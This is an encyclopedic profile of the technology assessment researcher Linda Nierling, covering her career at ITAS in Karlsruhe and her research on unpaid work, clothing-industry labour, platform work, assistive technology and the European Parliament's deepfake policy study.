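# Linda Nierling: Career and Research in Technology Assessment

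## Training, posts and place of work

Linda Nierling is a German social scientist who works in technology assessment and studies the social consequences of digital technology. She has worked since 2005 at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). Her ITAS staff page, *Dr. Linda Nierling*, listed her in May 2026 as head of the research group "Digital Technologies and Societal Change", but it is less certain that she still led it at the end of that year. She also co-leads Digital Transformation of Research (DiTraRe), a project on how digital tools are changing science, and she teaches, supervises doctoral students and sits on two editorial boards. Her field allows for a wide range of topics, and her publications run from volunteering and the clothing trade to deepfakes, which are recordings made or altered with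 AI to show people saying or doing things they never said or did.

### Technology assessment and the institute in Karlsruhe

Technology assessment (TA) is research on the possible consequences of a technology, meant to inform political and public decisions about it. For example, the makers of HR analytics, software with which personnel departments pool and analyse data about employees, mostly want to know whether it works. TA researchers also want to know which uses make sense, how the software affects employees' privacy, and whether anyone can trace how it arrived at a result. In 2026 the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which advises the federal parliament, published a report on HR analytics in public administration. According to ITAS's May newsletter (2026), the report sets out possible applications and requirements for data protection, traceability and responsible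 decision-making.

ITAS does this kind of work across many technologies, with research groups on radioactive waste, mobility, the bioeconomy and digital technology. It has around 170 staff, according to a job advertisement in University Positions' *University professorship W3*. A partner's description, 3DMM2O's *Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis*, stresses the institute's interest in unintended effects and says that its assessments are meant to give decision-makers options for policy and design. Armin Grunwald, who took his doctorate in physics and became a professor of the philosophy of technology, has directed the institute since 1999 and TAB since 2002, according to Balsillie School's *Armin Grunwald*.

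ITAS is closely linked to the Bundestag because it runs TAB. All the parliamentary groups and specialist committees can propose topics for the office to study, and the Bundestag's research committee approves the programme, as ITAS (2026) reported in July when a new round began. Two studies published around the same time dealt with the supply of rare earths and with "digital twins", or computer models, of cities that have to adapt to climate change. Nierling's own list includes a 2017 TAB report on mobile and digital communication at work.

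The arrangement with the European Parliament is looser. Its Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) commissions studies from outside researchers, and ITAS carries out some of them as a member of the European Technology Assessment Group, an association of institutes in several countries. Nierling worked on STOA studies of assistive technology for people with disabilities and, later, of deepfakes. Wihoforschung, a German portal for research on higher education, lists both parliaments among the institute's important external customers, along with the European Commission and various ministries. Clients therefore commission a good part of what ITAS researchers write, which is useful context for a publication list as mixed as Nierling's.

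### From environmental science to the sociology of work

Before turning to sociology, Nierling studied environmental sciences and business administration at the University of Lüneburg and ETH Zurich from 1999 to 2005, earning a diploma in environmental sciences. An early sign of her later direction is her 2006 study of corporate volunteering, in which firms encourage staff to do unpaid community work or release them to do it. Its main title translates as "working sustainably".

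She joined ITAS in October 2005, according to IFZ's *Nierling, Linda*. The institute then belonged to the Forschungszentrum Karlsruhe, a large research centre in the Helmholtz Association. On 1 October 2009 the centre merged with the Universität Karlsruhe to form KIT, according to the short university profile *Karlsruhe Institute of Technology*. The merger changed Nierling's employer, but she has worked at ITAS ever since graduating.

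In her first years there, she worked on her doctorate and on WORKS, a European research project on how globalisation was restructuring employment. Her doctoral project, an account of which had appeared in the institute's journal by 2006, concerned the recognition that people get for paid work and what this implies for a wider idea of work. For WORKS, she studied the German clothing industry. Both projects dealt with how work affects the rest of a person's life, but WORKS had an international team and its own programme.

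In 2008 she did a research stay at Luleå University of Technology in northern Sweden, in the Division of Gender and Innovation of its Department of Human Work Sciences. Her publication list includes two lectures from that autumn. The first, in October, connected the theory of recognition with the experiences of women who work in reindeer herding and fisheries. The second, in November, was about how gender affects working patterns in different occupations, and drew on the same line of research as her clothing studies.

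Nierling received a doctorate in sociology from Goethe University Frankfurt in 2011 for a thesis on recognition in sustainable forms of work. Edition sigma published the book version in 2013.

That same year she went to Graz in Austria, to the Institute for Advanced Studies on Science, Technology and Society (IAS-STS). The plan for her stay, which IFZ preserves, is the clearest early statement of how she meant to join the sociology of work to her employer's subject. Scholars had once studied technology and work together, she argued, both in industrial sociology and in TA. The connection had weakened as industrial work lost its central place in the economy, and yet new technologies kept changing how people work. She proposed to proceed in three steps:

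1. reconstruct how the older studies had understood the relationship between technology and work;
2. find out how current research on technology, gender and work, including TA, treats the topic;
3. use newer fields such as robotics, health care and autonomous systems to reopen the debate.

She had already begun to move towards the plan's subject before she wrote it. In 2012 she had contributed to a short study of service robots in care, and her talk at the Graz institute's conference in May 2013 took technical support for elderly people as its case. She continued with the theme after Graz. In November 2015 she spoke at a workshop in Karlsruhe titled "Technology and Work from a TA Perspective", nearly the same title as that of her Graz project.

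### The research group

ITAS's account of Nierling's career gives no dates after Graz. The staff page lists her as head of "Digital Technologies and Societal Change" without a starting date, and no other public record used here gives one.

Nierling's research group in its present form, and her headship of it, probably date from the reorganisation of ITAS between 2018 and 2021, or later. In June 2018 ITAS announced that the sociologist Andreas Lösch had become co-head of "Knowledge society and knowledge policy", which was then one of the institute's "research areas". By March 2021 the institute had "research groups" instead, as its *New deputy heads for the institute* (2021) shows. Nothing on record connects Nierling's group to Lösch's old area, although her long-standing co-author Bettina-Johanna Krings also headed that area. The group's earlier name, if it had one, is unknown.

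It is also unclear whether Nierling's headship has ended and, if so, when. At the end of November 2026, ITAS's *Research group “Digital Technologies and Societal Change” (DigIT)* named only Reinhard Heil, a colleague of hers who works on AI. The matching page for a neighbouring group, ITAS's *Research group “Socio-Technical Futures and Policies” (STZP)*, names only Lösch, an experienced head of such units. If the institute uses that spot for the head of the group, Heil had taken over by then, but he may equally have been a contact person or a stand-in. The institute's newsletters of May and July 2026 carried personnel news but mentioned no change, so any handover would have come in the second half of the year. Nierling was still at the institute in October 2026, when ITAS's *Digital Transformation of Research (DiTraRe)* listed her as a contact for that project.

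The group studies digital technologies together with the social changes around them. ITAS lists the group's subjects as digital democracy, trust in AI and its risks, governance, and the digitalisation of work. Its members use both standard social science methods and digital ones. They try to bring social questions into technology while engineers are still designing it, which requires working with technical departments.

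Four other researchers work in the group with Heil and Nierling, according to the staff pages *Clemens Ackerl, M.A*, *Lucas Staab, M.Sc*, *Dr. Felix Gnisa* and *Dr. Jascha Bareis*. Ackerl studies people's expectations of new technology and electricity grid operators' trust in AI. Staab works on AI governance and disinformation. Gnisa studies the democratisation of work and the economy, the closest of the four researchers' subjects to Nierling's own background. Bareis studies AI policy, including the stories that governments tell in their national AI strategies.

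As head of the group, Nierling has not led all of its members' projects. Heil led ITAS's *Social trust in learning systems*, which ran from 2020 to 2025 with Nierling on the team. He also led ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, a project of 2024 and 2025 on whether AI could escape human control, with Ackerl and Bareis but without Nierling. He leads ITAS's *How is generative AI changing knowledge production?*, a 2026 project, also without her, although its question is close to that of DiTraRe, which she co-leads. DiTraRe itself belongs to other units of the institute, according to ITAS's *Digital Transformation of Research (DiTraRe)*.

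### Editing, teaching and supervision

Nierling is on the editorial boards of two journals. One is the institute's own, TATuP, the *Journal for Technology Assessment in Theory and Practice*. Each issue has a special topic, and the 2026 topics have included future warfare and science fiction. Editorial board members usually advise on such topics and review papers or help find reviewers, but ITAS does not specify what she does. She has written for TATuP since 2006, at first mostly conference reports and book reviews, and her publications include the introductions to its special topics on post-growth in 2016 and value judgements in TA in 2019. MDPI publishes the other journal, *Societies*, which covers the social sciences more broadly and published an article of hers on assistive technology in 2020.

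She teaches at KIT's Faculty of Humanities and Social Sciences, where she is also a KIT Associate Fellow. The fellowship gives her the right to supervise and examine doctoral students at the faculty. At German universities, this right normally comes with a professorship or with the habilitation, a further qualification after the doctorate, and her staff page mentions neither.

She is also one of the scientists in a doctoral college, a structured programme for a group of doctoral students, on accessibility through AI-based assistive technology. Assistive technology means devices and software that help people with disabilities do things or take part in social life. A July 2025 talk in Karlsruhe on the social and ethical aspects of AI for people with disabilities illustrates what a social scientist can contribute to the programme.

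Nierling has presented several times at meetings of the Netzwerk Technikfolgenabschätzung (NTA), the network of TA researchers in the German-speaking countries. She also lists two talks at the fifth European TA conference, held in Karlsruhe in July 2022, one on deepfakes and misinformation and one on past visions of work. ITAS lists no office in the network for her and no part in organising the conference. She was not on the institute's steering committee in April 2025.

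### Collaborators and aims

Nierling has written most of her publications with others, often the same few people. Krings, who studied political science, sociology and anthropology at Heidelberg according to FCT NOVA's *Knowledge Society*, has been writing with her about work since at least 2009. With Leonhard Hennen, a sociologist at ITAS, she has written mainly about TA itself. Helge Torgersen, of the Institute of Technology Assessment at the Austrian Academy of Sciences in Vienna, joined them for a handbook chapter on value judgements in 2021. Maria João Maia is her usual co-author on assistive technology and co-wrote the article in *Societies*. Jutta Jahnel, who coordinated Heil's project on uncontrollable AI, worked with Nierling on trust in learning systems and on deepfakes. Constanze Scherz co-leads DiTraRe with her and is deputy head of the institute, according to ITAS. The most recent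 regular co-author is Angelina Sophie Dähms, a member of the DiTraRe team, who is credited with Nierling on most of that project's papers and talks since 2025.

On her staff page, Nierling says she wants "to better understand digital transformation in order to shape it" towards sustainable development with people at its centre. She is interested in how digital technologies affect individuals, organisations and society, and she considers developing new research methods, especially digital ones, part of her work.

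Nierling states on her staff page that she wants to shape technology in a particular direction, which not every adviser to a parliament would do, and she has taken part in her field's debate about whether technology assessment (TA) can or should be neutral. She also brings this commitment to audiences abroad. For a seminar in May 2026 at the Post-Growth Lab of the University of Vigo in Spain, she announced a talk that would go from the risks of AI to the use of generative AI in science and end with a critical look at digitalisation from the standpoint of post-growth, the idea that rich societies should stop depending on economic growth. The abstract in Post-Growth Lab's *Seminar Linda Nierling* (2026) describes TA as a practice that encourages reflection so that people can shape advances in science and technology. The seminar was also to include a joint discussion of "alternative pathways".

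## Research on paid, unpaid and platform work

Nierling's interest in post-growth goes back to her doctoral thesis on extended work, a concept of work that includes care, volunteering and making things for oneself as well as paid jobs. Birgit Blättel-Mink of Goethe University and Stephan Voswinkel of the Frankfurt Institute for Social Research supervised the thesis, and Krings advised her in Karlsruhe, according to ITAS's *The relationship between work and life*.

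### Recognition without pay

The idea of extended work came from a German debate about unemployment. Industry shed jobs after the oil crisis of the 1970s, and by the 1990s some writers had concluded that society was running out of work. One camp wanted shorter hours, so that more people could share the available jobs. Another wanted looser labour markets and more growth. A third wanted to extend the definition of work beyond paid jobs. Feminist scholars had argued since the 1970s that housework and care are work too, and authors such as André Gorz and Ulrich Beck now built social models that combined paid and unpaid activity. Most of these models would have given people more time and a livelihood that did not depend on a job. None caught on, and Nierling (2013) notes in *Anerkennung in erweiterter Arbeit*, a summary of her thesis, that few researchers had done empirical work to find out why.

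She looked for the answer in recognition. The philosopher Axel Honneth, drawing on Hegel and on the social psychologist George Herbert Mead, holds that people can only form a sound relation to themselves if others recognise them. He distinguishes three kinds of recognition:

- **Love** comes from family, friends and other close relationships. It affirms a person's needs and feelings and gives them self-confidence.
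- **Law** gives people rights, either as human beings or as members of a group such as employees, and with them self-respect.
- **Solidarity**, or social esteem, goes to people for what they contribute to shared goals. It gives them self-esteem.

A job can supply all of these through a contract, a salary and the company of colleagues. Unpaid work fits the scheme badly because Honneth has only paid work in mind when he writes about achievement. Nierling first tried sorting recognition into interpersonal, organisational and societal levels, according to the abstract of *The recognition of work* (2007). In a 2011 article, *Anerkennung als Analysekategorie für erweiterte Arbeit*, she kept Honneth's three spheres and widened solidarity. She argues that people judge their achievements in unpaid work by "soft" signs: what friends and fellow workers think, how they do in several settings, and whether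 the work fulfils them. This change makes the theory usable for unpaid work, but if friendship and self-fulfilment count towards esteem, it becomes hard to tell esteem from love, or to say which enjoyable hobbies would not bring recognition.

For the thesis, she conducted 27 interviews in 2008 and 2009 at three organisations, which she chose for their differences and gave pseudonyms. The most positive case is the "Centre for Creativity", a non-profit in a large German city where people pay a fee to use workshops for wood, metal, textiles, pottery and jewellery. They make things for their own use, from kitchen furniture to garden sculptures. *This is a bit of the good life* (Nierling, 2012) analyses ten interviews from the centre, each lasting one to three hours.

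The title is a remark by Edgar, a retired man who told her that the workshop gave him the courage to face life. "You feel self-confident, you really can do something," he said. In the sphere of law, Edgar gets almost nothing from the centre, since he has no contract, earns no social security credits and does not formally belong to the organisation. Nierling thinks informal rules make up for some of this, because people at the centre begin to feel responsible for regular duties. Esteem is easier to get, as the centre holds exhibitions and keeps a "stage" for unfinished pieces, where other users can judge the workmanship. People also do favours in return for, in Edgar's example, "a cake or something else". Nierling finds love in the friendly, almost family-like company and in the objects people make, many of them presents for relatives. Another user, Cornelia, said she felt liked as soon as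 she came through the door.

Several interviewees had started at the centre during a change in their lives, such as retirement, and the work made up for disrespect they had experienced elsewhere. But interviews with ten people who evidently enjoy their workshop can only show what unpaid work offers at its best. Edgar is also retired and presumably has a pension, so he doesn't need income from the things he makes.

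Things were very different at "Zukunft e.V.", an association in a region with high unemployment that tried to introduce jobless young people to unpaid work. Its founders benefited, combining paid and voluntary work, putting their own ideas into practice and getting outside attention. The other staff and the young people still measured themselves by paid work and judged their standing in the association by whether they had an employment contract. Some of the young people had "one-euro jobs", which pay a token sum on top of state benefits. They mostly carried out fixed tasks and seldom had the chance to try out their own skills. Relationships were close but full of conflict, and many felt excluded.

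The third organisation, "Natur AG", was a company with a programme to help employees balance work and private life. Its staff cared a great deal about their jobs but kept to a 40-hour week, unlike employees in comparable firms that the American sociologist Arlie Hochschild had studied. They got recognition from their contracts and from chances to develop. Friendships mattered less, and the firm's formal structures eased some of the emotional strain of conflicts. The comparison with Zukunft e.V. suggests that warm, informal organisations are not necessarily better at recognising people.

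Nierling concludes that the legal difference between paid and unpaid work is too large for organisations to even out, and that informal rules have only a limited effect. Her 2012 article, which covers only the Centre for Creativity, is more positive.

### Who can afford to work unpaid

Unpaid work may bring esteem, but it brings no income or social insurance, and people who lack those gain least from it. Nierling concedes that extended work is a model only for people who are already secure. She writes that unpaid work does not make up for the disrespect that comes with unemployment, and that people now have few ways of supporting themselves outside the labour market. The title of the book version asks whether extended work is an answer to the crisis of paid work. Her findings suggest that it mostly isn't, although the debate about extended work began as a response to mass unemployment.

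Nierling argues that people with a secure income can find esteem and company in unpaid work on their own terms, and that it can make them less dependent on the labour market. For everyone else, she calls for measures that cover basic needs, such as social welfare or a basic income, and for changes in working time. She expects paid work to remain central even under degrowth, the proposal that rich societies should produce and consume less for ecological and social reasons. Her model is "mixed work", in which people keep a job at the core and combine it with other activities they choose.

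The 2012 article also suggests that the shift towards degrowth can begin with individuals, who discover that unpaid work is good for them and change their values. The evidence from Zukunft e.V. is against this, because the young people there had done unpaid work themselves and wanted a contract. It seems more likely that security has to come before any change of values.

In *Towards a critical understanding of work in ecological economics*, Gerold, Hoffmann and Aigner (2023) dispute the usual view that work is good for health, inclusion and personal development. They describe it as an institution that uses up resources, drives consumption and keeps people under outside control. This criticism applies more to the paid job at the centre of mixed work than to a pottery workshop. In 2020, Nierling returned to the subject of unpaid work with an article that used recognition theory to examine the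 potential and limits of volunteering.

### WORKS: designers, deadlines and gender

While writing about unpaid work, Nierling also studied changes in paid work. The WORKS project, which began in 2005 with European Commission funding, brought together seventeen institutes in fourteen countries. It focused on how companies were splitting up their production and moving it around the world (Krings, Nierling and colleagues 2009, *Working time, gender and work-life balance*). The project combined theory, statistics and policy analysis with case studies of organisations and occupations. There were 58 organisational case studies in four sectors (Krings, Nierling and Pedaci 2009, in Italian). For the occupational part, researchers carried out 30 case studies and 246 interviews between June 2006 and May 2007.

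According to *How restructuring is changing occupations* (Valenduc, Vendramin and colleagues, 2007), Patricia Vendramin led the scientific side of the occupational studies, and Nierling and Krings coordinated the final report with her and Gérard Valenduc. Nierling and Krings also wrote its chapters on IT researchers, production workers and logistics workers. Valenduc and Maïra Muchnik wrote the chapter on fashion designers across Europe. Nierling's own work on designers concerns Germany and is based on the organisational studies.

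For *The impact of global forces on the individual* (2010), Nierling and Krings used five case studies of German clothing companies, three on design and two on logistics, with three to seven interviews in each. They also interviewed a trade union representative and the national textile association. The industry was a good test case because it globalised early. German firms began moving their sewing abroad in the 1970s, and by the mid-2000s only about 5 percent of production remained in Germany. About 45,000 people still worked in the sector, mostly in design, marketing and logistics.

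Nierling and Krings trace the pressure on designers back to chains such as H&M and Zara, which control everything from the first sketch to the shop and can get a garment from design to delivery in 10 to 15 days. Medium-sized German firms could not copy the whole model, but they brought out more collections a year. Designers therefore had less time for each collection, and design software did not save enough time to compensate. One designer had four weeks to get ceremonial waistcoats through production but could not speed up the fabric supplier's weaving. Designers also took on marketing, sales and coordination, often under the new title of "product manager". One firm judged designers by sales figures and moved some of them from permanent posts into self-employment, which shifted some of the company's risks onto them.

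Employees set their own hours and in practice worked long ones. Asked about private life, the designer with the waistcoats said that the designers in the same age group were all unmarried, and that the women who had a child had stopped working or gone back to tailoring. This is one person's account of some acquaintances, from a menswear firm with 180 employees. Nierling and Krings also avoid generalizing about the firms they visited. All were under market pressure, but they responded in different ways, and many kept long-standing ties to their region and their staff.

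The project found that work across Europe had become more intense to a greater extent than it had become longer. In *Out of control*, Krings, Nierling and Pedaci (2010) argue that employees had to adapt to a faster pace and heavier workloads, and that women bore most of the consequences at home. How badly women were affected depended on their jobs. Women in highly skilled occupations had enough control over their time to develop their own strategies, while those in less skilled work had to fit in with timetables that others set and were more likely to keep to traditional family roles.

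Nierling's *Future gender relations in global restructuring processes* (2008) draws on 222 of the interviews, leaving out those with logistics workers, to forecast gender relations in three occupational groups. In manufacturing, she saw little change between men and women despite the reorganisation. In public-sector customer service, she expected women's position to get worse. In knowledge-based occupations, such as IT and design, she saw new openings for women. IT companies had begun to want project managers and people who could deal with customers, which created opportunities for graduates in subjects such as psychology and linguistics, who are more often women.

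The clothing study is hard to reconcile with that last forecast, because designers belong to the group with the new openings, yet mothers may leave a career even when it is open to women. Nierling says in a footnote that women who took up such options had to follow male working lives. This also matters for her thesis, because someone who works a designer's hours has little time for any unpaid work.

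### Mobile work, platforms and freelancers

From about 2014 Nierling turned to digital work. Many of her audiences had a stake in how it developed, including works councils, the trade union federation in Karlsruhe and, in 2019, a network on automated industry run by the metalworkers' union IG Metall. She also studied less obvious effects of technology, and in 2017 presented first observations on how factory work changes when production has to follow an uneven supply of solar and wind power. ITAS's list of her publications mostly leaves out co-authors, so her share in each text is often unclear.

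This research includes the 2017 TAB report on mobile communication at work, which TAB also published in a short version in German and English. Its subject follows on from WORKS. A designer in 2007 already had trouble keeping work out of the evening, and a smartphone makes it easier for work to continue at home.

Nierling next studied crowd work, in which people get paid tasks, and often carry them out, through an online platform. Between 2019 and 2021 she took part in Crowdwork, a European project on how such workers can find collective representation. The German work started with a 2020 overview of the academic and public debate. Four chapters followed in *Digital Labour Platforms* (2021), a book that Krings co-edited with António Moniz and others. They cover the national context, two trades and recommendations for Germany.

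Platforms did not simply get their way in either trade. Taxi associations took Uber to court under the Passenger Transport Act and won, a result the chapter's title sums up as "No Crowdwork". The chapter on food delivery is about whether couriers were moving from crowd work to regular employment. Because competitors rather than drivers brought the taxi case, it is weak evidence of what platform workers can achieve for themselves. It does fit the main result of the thesis, that the legal form of work matters more than anything people can arrange informally.

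A 2023 article in the *Journal of Labor and Society* turns to more skilled workers, examining how crowd work changes the working conditions and autonomy of IT freelancers. Their situation complicates Nierling's earlier finding in WORKS that control over their time protected skilled employees. Freelancers are supposed to have the most control over their time, but a platform that stands between them and their clients can reduce it. Like the self-employed fashion designers, they also bear the risk when orders stop coming in.

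### Degrowth and technology chosen by workers

Nierling and Krings examined digitalisation and extended work together in a chapter for a book on post-growth work, published in German in 2019 and in English in 2021 as "Digitalisation and concepts of extended work". Nierling had written on a related subject in 2010, the "prosumer", a consumer who also produces. The thesis offers a fair test of any hope that digital technology will make room for unpaid work. Cheap tools and online communities can help people make things and find others who do the same, but they don't provide an income. When machines save time in a company, employees gain that time only if someone makes sure their working hours are reduced.

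Degrowth raises the broader question of which machines to keep if production is to shrink. Nierling introduced a session on this question at the degrowth conference in Venice in 2012, and proposed a normative framework for degrowth technologies in Leipzig two years later. The subtitle of a 2018 article on her publication list, in the *Journal of Cleaner Production*, gives four standards for technologies, which should be feasible, viable, appropriate and convivial. The social critic Ivan Illich used "convivial" for tools that people can control themselves instead of depending on experts or large organisations. By that standard, even an efficient delivery platform does much worse than a workshop lathe.

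Her more recent work on worker-led innovation applies a similar thought to companies. It includes a 2024 article on democratic technology design in *WSI-Mitteilungen*, a journal close to the trade unions, and the question is what technology would look like if employees had a say in it from the start. A series of talks for works councils and unions in Karlsruhe in December 2022 presented three kinds of case, each of which gives workers something different to decide:

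- With conversion plans, employees propose what else their factory could make.
- In CoopCycle, a federation of bicycle delivery cooperatives, couriers share the software that organises their work.
- At Mondragón, the large Basque group of cooperatives, workers own the businesses and can vote on how to run them.

The talk on conversion plans, "Future in the past?", rightly has a question as its title, because employees who draw up a plan do not gain the power to carry it out. The owners still decide what to produce. Cooperatives avoid this problem, but they still have to compete. Competition from H&M and Zara led managers at the German clothing firms to speed up their designers' work. Couriers who own their platform also face competition, and may set themselves deadlines they would have resented from a boss.

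AI now raises the same issue in many more workplaces, but Nierling was not on the team for ITAS's main partnership with local companies on the subject. Krings, together with Moniz and Philipp Frey, led the institute's part in this project, *Artificial Intelligence for Working and Learning in the Karlsruhe Region (KARL)*, which ran from 2021 to 2026. They drew up ethical criteria for AI at work, with the stated goal of avoiding job losses and preparing employees for the changes. Researchers can set such a goal, but companies decide whom to hire, which is a good reason to ask what workers would choose, as Nierling has.

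## Studies for the European Parliament on assistive technology and deepfakes

Nierling also worked on two studies for STOA, the European Parliament's technology panel. In the first, on assistive technology, she and her colleagues asked people with disabilities what they wanted from their devices. She later asked a similar question about what technology employees would choose. The second study was about deepfakes, which most affect the people whose faces are used without their consent.

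### What disabled people want from technology

The assistive technology study followed a STOA event on the subject in June 2015. The study ran from February 2016 to September 2017, and the Parliament published the results in January 2018 as four reports and a summary. According to the summary, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Assistive technologies for people with disabilities* (2018), ITAS led the work with partners at the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, the Austrian Academy of Sciences and Responsible Technology. Philip Boucher, the parliamentary official responsible for the project, wrote the summary. Nierling is the first of ten authors on Part III, which covers the views of users and experts.

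The team chose three disabilities: blindness and visual impairment, deafness and hearing impairment, and autism. It compared the rules in Germany, Hungary, Portugal and Sweden, which differ in size, culture and wealth. All four had adopted the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, in force since 2008. The convention moved away from a medical view of disability, in which a person needs treatment, towards a social one, in which society has to remove barriers. Barriers sometimes disappear by accident. Email replaced many phone calls at work, for example, which made it easier for people with hearing impairments to take part.

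Ordinary technology can thus be assistive. Assistive technology can also come into general use, as with the text-to-speech function on smartphones, which began as an aid for people with visual impairments. The experts the team interviewed disagreed on what counts as assistive technology. The classification matters in practice because the maker has to meet stricter requirements if the law treats a device as a medical product. These requirements may improve the device, but they also make it more expensive and delay its release.

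For Part III, the researchers ran a Europe-wide online survey of people with the three disabilities and two sets of expert interviews. They also discussed the project with politicians, experts and disability organisations at a workshop in the Parliament in January 2017, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Assistive technologies for the inclusion of people with disabilities*. The most useful result is why some people do not use assistive technology. Blind people mostly went without because another person helped them, deaf people said the devices did not meet their needs, and autistic people lacked information about what was available, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Assistive technologies for people with disabilities Part III* (2018). Cost was also an important reason for all three groups. A single subsidy scheme would therefore miss much of the problem,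 because it would not help people who have never heard of a device or have found that it doesn't work for them.

Respondents wanted devices that were easy to use, flexible, adaptable and affordable. They thought the national health system should provide the devices and social security should pay for them. Most were unhappy with the existing rules. They were also open to new technology and optimistic about it, but people who answer an online survey are already comfortable with computers, so the optimism may not extend to everyone with these disabilities.

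Devices do little to change other people's attitudes, which respondents also described as a barrier. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that autistic people can face prejudice from the start of their working lives. All three disabilities can be invisible, so a conspicuous device may reveal a disability that its user would have preferred to keep private. Some people also object to the idea that they need fixing. Parts of the deaf community see themselves as a minority with its own language and culture, and the autism rights movement describes autism as a natural difference between people.

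The policy conclusions called for little new technology. The team wanted governments to make better use of existing devices, enforce existing rules and work on public attitudes. It also wanted disabled people to help design future devices, specialists to advise users on them, and health workers, public servants and web developers to receive training. In a 2018 press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Maia said that "technology alone is not enough." Part IV covered the law, particularly how assistive technology might change the rules on liability, privacy and autonomy.

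Nierling's publication list includes a March 2018 presentation of the employment findings to the Parliament's employment committee. She criticised governments in *Technology solutions must keep social context in mind*, an interview with the rehabilitation and care trade fair REHACARE. She said none of the four countries was a great example of digital accessibility, partly because organisations faced no sanctions for ignoring the rules. She expected the European Accessibility Act to remove many of the barriers. The EU adopted the law in 2019, and its requirements have applied since June 2025.

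### When an aid reduces autonomy

The expert interviews also became the basis of the article in *Societies*. In *Assistive Technologies*, Nierling and Maia find that digitalisation brings major opportunities and challenges for independent living, education and employment. They argue for a "socio-technical" approach to development, which means planning a device together with the people and institutions around it. For instance, a blind pupil with a screen reader also needs textbooks that the software can read and a teacher who knows how to use it.

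By 2025 the assistive devices under study included AI systems. "Enabling Dilemmas of AI for Disabled Individuals", a paper on Nierling's publication list, appeared in that year's conference proceedings from Graz, and a related talk dealt with AI and disabled people's autonomy, according to ITAS.

The same aid can both increase and reduce autonomy. A blind person with an AI app that reads letters aloud no longer has to show a bank statement to a neighbour. But the user may be unable to tell when the app has misread a figure, and the contents of the letter may end up with a technology company. An authority might also decide that the app replaces a paid human assistant, which would take a choice away from the user even if the app worked perfectly.

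Autistic people could face a different version of the problem with AI that rewrites their emails in a more conventional style. It may help them get and keep a job, but it leaves all the adapting to them, when colleagues could learn to accept a blunt email. In both examples, a good test of autonomy is whether people can refuse the aid without losing their support or their job. Engineers cannot guarantee this by improving the software. This view is consistent with a 2022 book chapter in which Tanja Bratan, Nierling and Maia consider technical and human support together.

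### The deepfake study

Nierling had a smaller role in the second study. According to ITAS's *Tackling Deepfakes in the new AI Legislative Framework*, the Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands coordinated it, and Jahnel led the ITAS team, which included Nierling and Hennen and handled social, ethical and legal aspects. The Parliament published the study in July 2021. Nierling and her six co-authors signed it as a group, so her share of the text is unclear.

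In *Tackling deepfakes in European policy*, van Huijstee, van Boheemen and colleagues (2021) reviewed recent research, 35 reports by companies, public bodies and other organisations, and the relevant EU policies. They also looked around online forums where people exchange deepfakes and the software for making them. They interviewed nine experts, and three others reviewed the draft policy options. These methods were a reasonable way to collect ideas but could not show which would work. The study lists the options without recommending any over the rest. Mariëtte van Huijstee of the Rathenau Institute was more direct, telling the European Science-Media Hub that a ban might be justified for non-consensual pornography and political disinformation campaigns.

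The study distinguishes three kinds of harm:

- Psychological harm includes bullying, intimidation and extortion with fake sexual images.
- Financial harm includes fraud. In one case, a criminal used a cloned voice to pose as a company head and obtain a transfer to a Hungarian bank account.
- Societal harm includes damage to elections, courts and the news media, and a general loss of trust.

One deepfake can cause all these kinds of harm, because harm spreads from a person to a group and then to society. A fake sex video of a journalist humiliates her and frightens her family. Readers may doubt her newspaper, and other women may stay out of public life. Sometimes the mere possibility of a deepfake causes harm. In Gabon, after the president had been out of sight for months, a rumour spread that a video of him was a deepfake, and the study links the rumour to a failed military coup. The study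 predicted that people would have to become more sceptical of all recordings, which also helps liars, who can dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

Most known deepfakes are sexual, though political cases get much of the attention. The study cites an estimate by the company Sensity that 90 to 95 percent are non-consensual pornography, and that about 90 percent of these target women. Jahnel more recently put these figures at 98 and 99 percent, but warned that many cases go unreported. In *Deepfakes*, the Bundestag's technology assessment office (TAB) calls the few existing studies unreliable. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but nobody seriously disputes that women are the main victims.

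### One video, five points of intervention

Van Huijstee and her co-authors sort their options into five "dimensions", which correspond to the people and technology involved in a deepfake. In one scenario that shows how these fit together, somebody tries to discredit an investigative journalist by putting her face on the body of a performer in a pornographic video and posting it anonymously. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub was the victim of a similar attack in 2018.

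The technology dimension concerns the software used to make deepfakes, which companies and hobby programmers supply. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act put the duty to label deepfakes on the people who make them. One option was to oblige suppliers to build labelling into their tools as well.

The creation dimension concerns the person who makes the video, who is unlikely to label it voluntarily. Van Huijstee and colleagues therefore suggest banning certain uses and extending criminal law. German law at the time prohibited distributing such a video but not producing it. Even under a tougher law, the police would have to find the makers, who usually hide their identity.

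Once a deepfake video is online, the damage depends largely on how widely it spreads. For the circulation dimension, the study includes a duty for platforms to remove a deepfake when the victim reports it. Platforms could handle victims' reports first. A human would make the decision, and the person who posted the video could appeal. Platforms could also slow sharing, for example by limiting the size of chat groups.

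The journalist, the "target", already has legal claims because the video uses her image and personal data, but she has to pursue them while strangers are watching it. Many victims are in no state to do this. A national advisory service could help her get the video removed, identify the perpetrator, go to court and find psychological support.

Finally, the audience decides whether to believe the video and pass it on. The option here is to teach people, from primary school onwards, to check a video before they share it. This can backfire, as in an experiment cited in the study, where people who had heard that a political video might be fake also distrusted real videos and were no better at telling the two apart. Education about fakes would also do little for the journalist, because viewers can know that the video is fake and still use it to humiliate her, so lessons about consent would probably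 help her more.

Several of these measures depend on detecting the fake, and the study warns against relying on software for this. A detector may do well on a standard collection of known deepfakes and fail on new ones. Small changes in a forger's method can make it much less reliable. Social media and chat apps compress videos, which removes some of the traces that detectors look for. There is also evidence that detectors work better on men, although most victims of sexual deepfakes are women.

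Another problem is that forgers can use a good public detector to adjust their fakes until they pass. The study considered restricting the best detectors to users such as the police, but this would leave everyone else less able to spot fakes. Four years later, TAB reported that detectors could still help forgers improve their work, and that they tend to specialise in particular types of deepfake.

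### The law in December 2026

EU law now contains rules close to several of the study's options. The study may not have led to them, since the Parliament also had many other sources of advice and five years of further scandals to consider.

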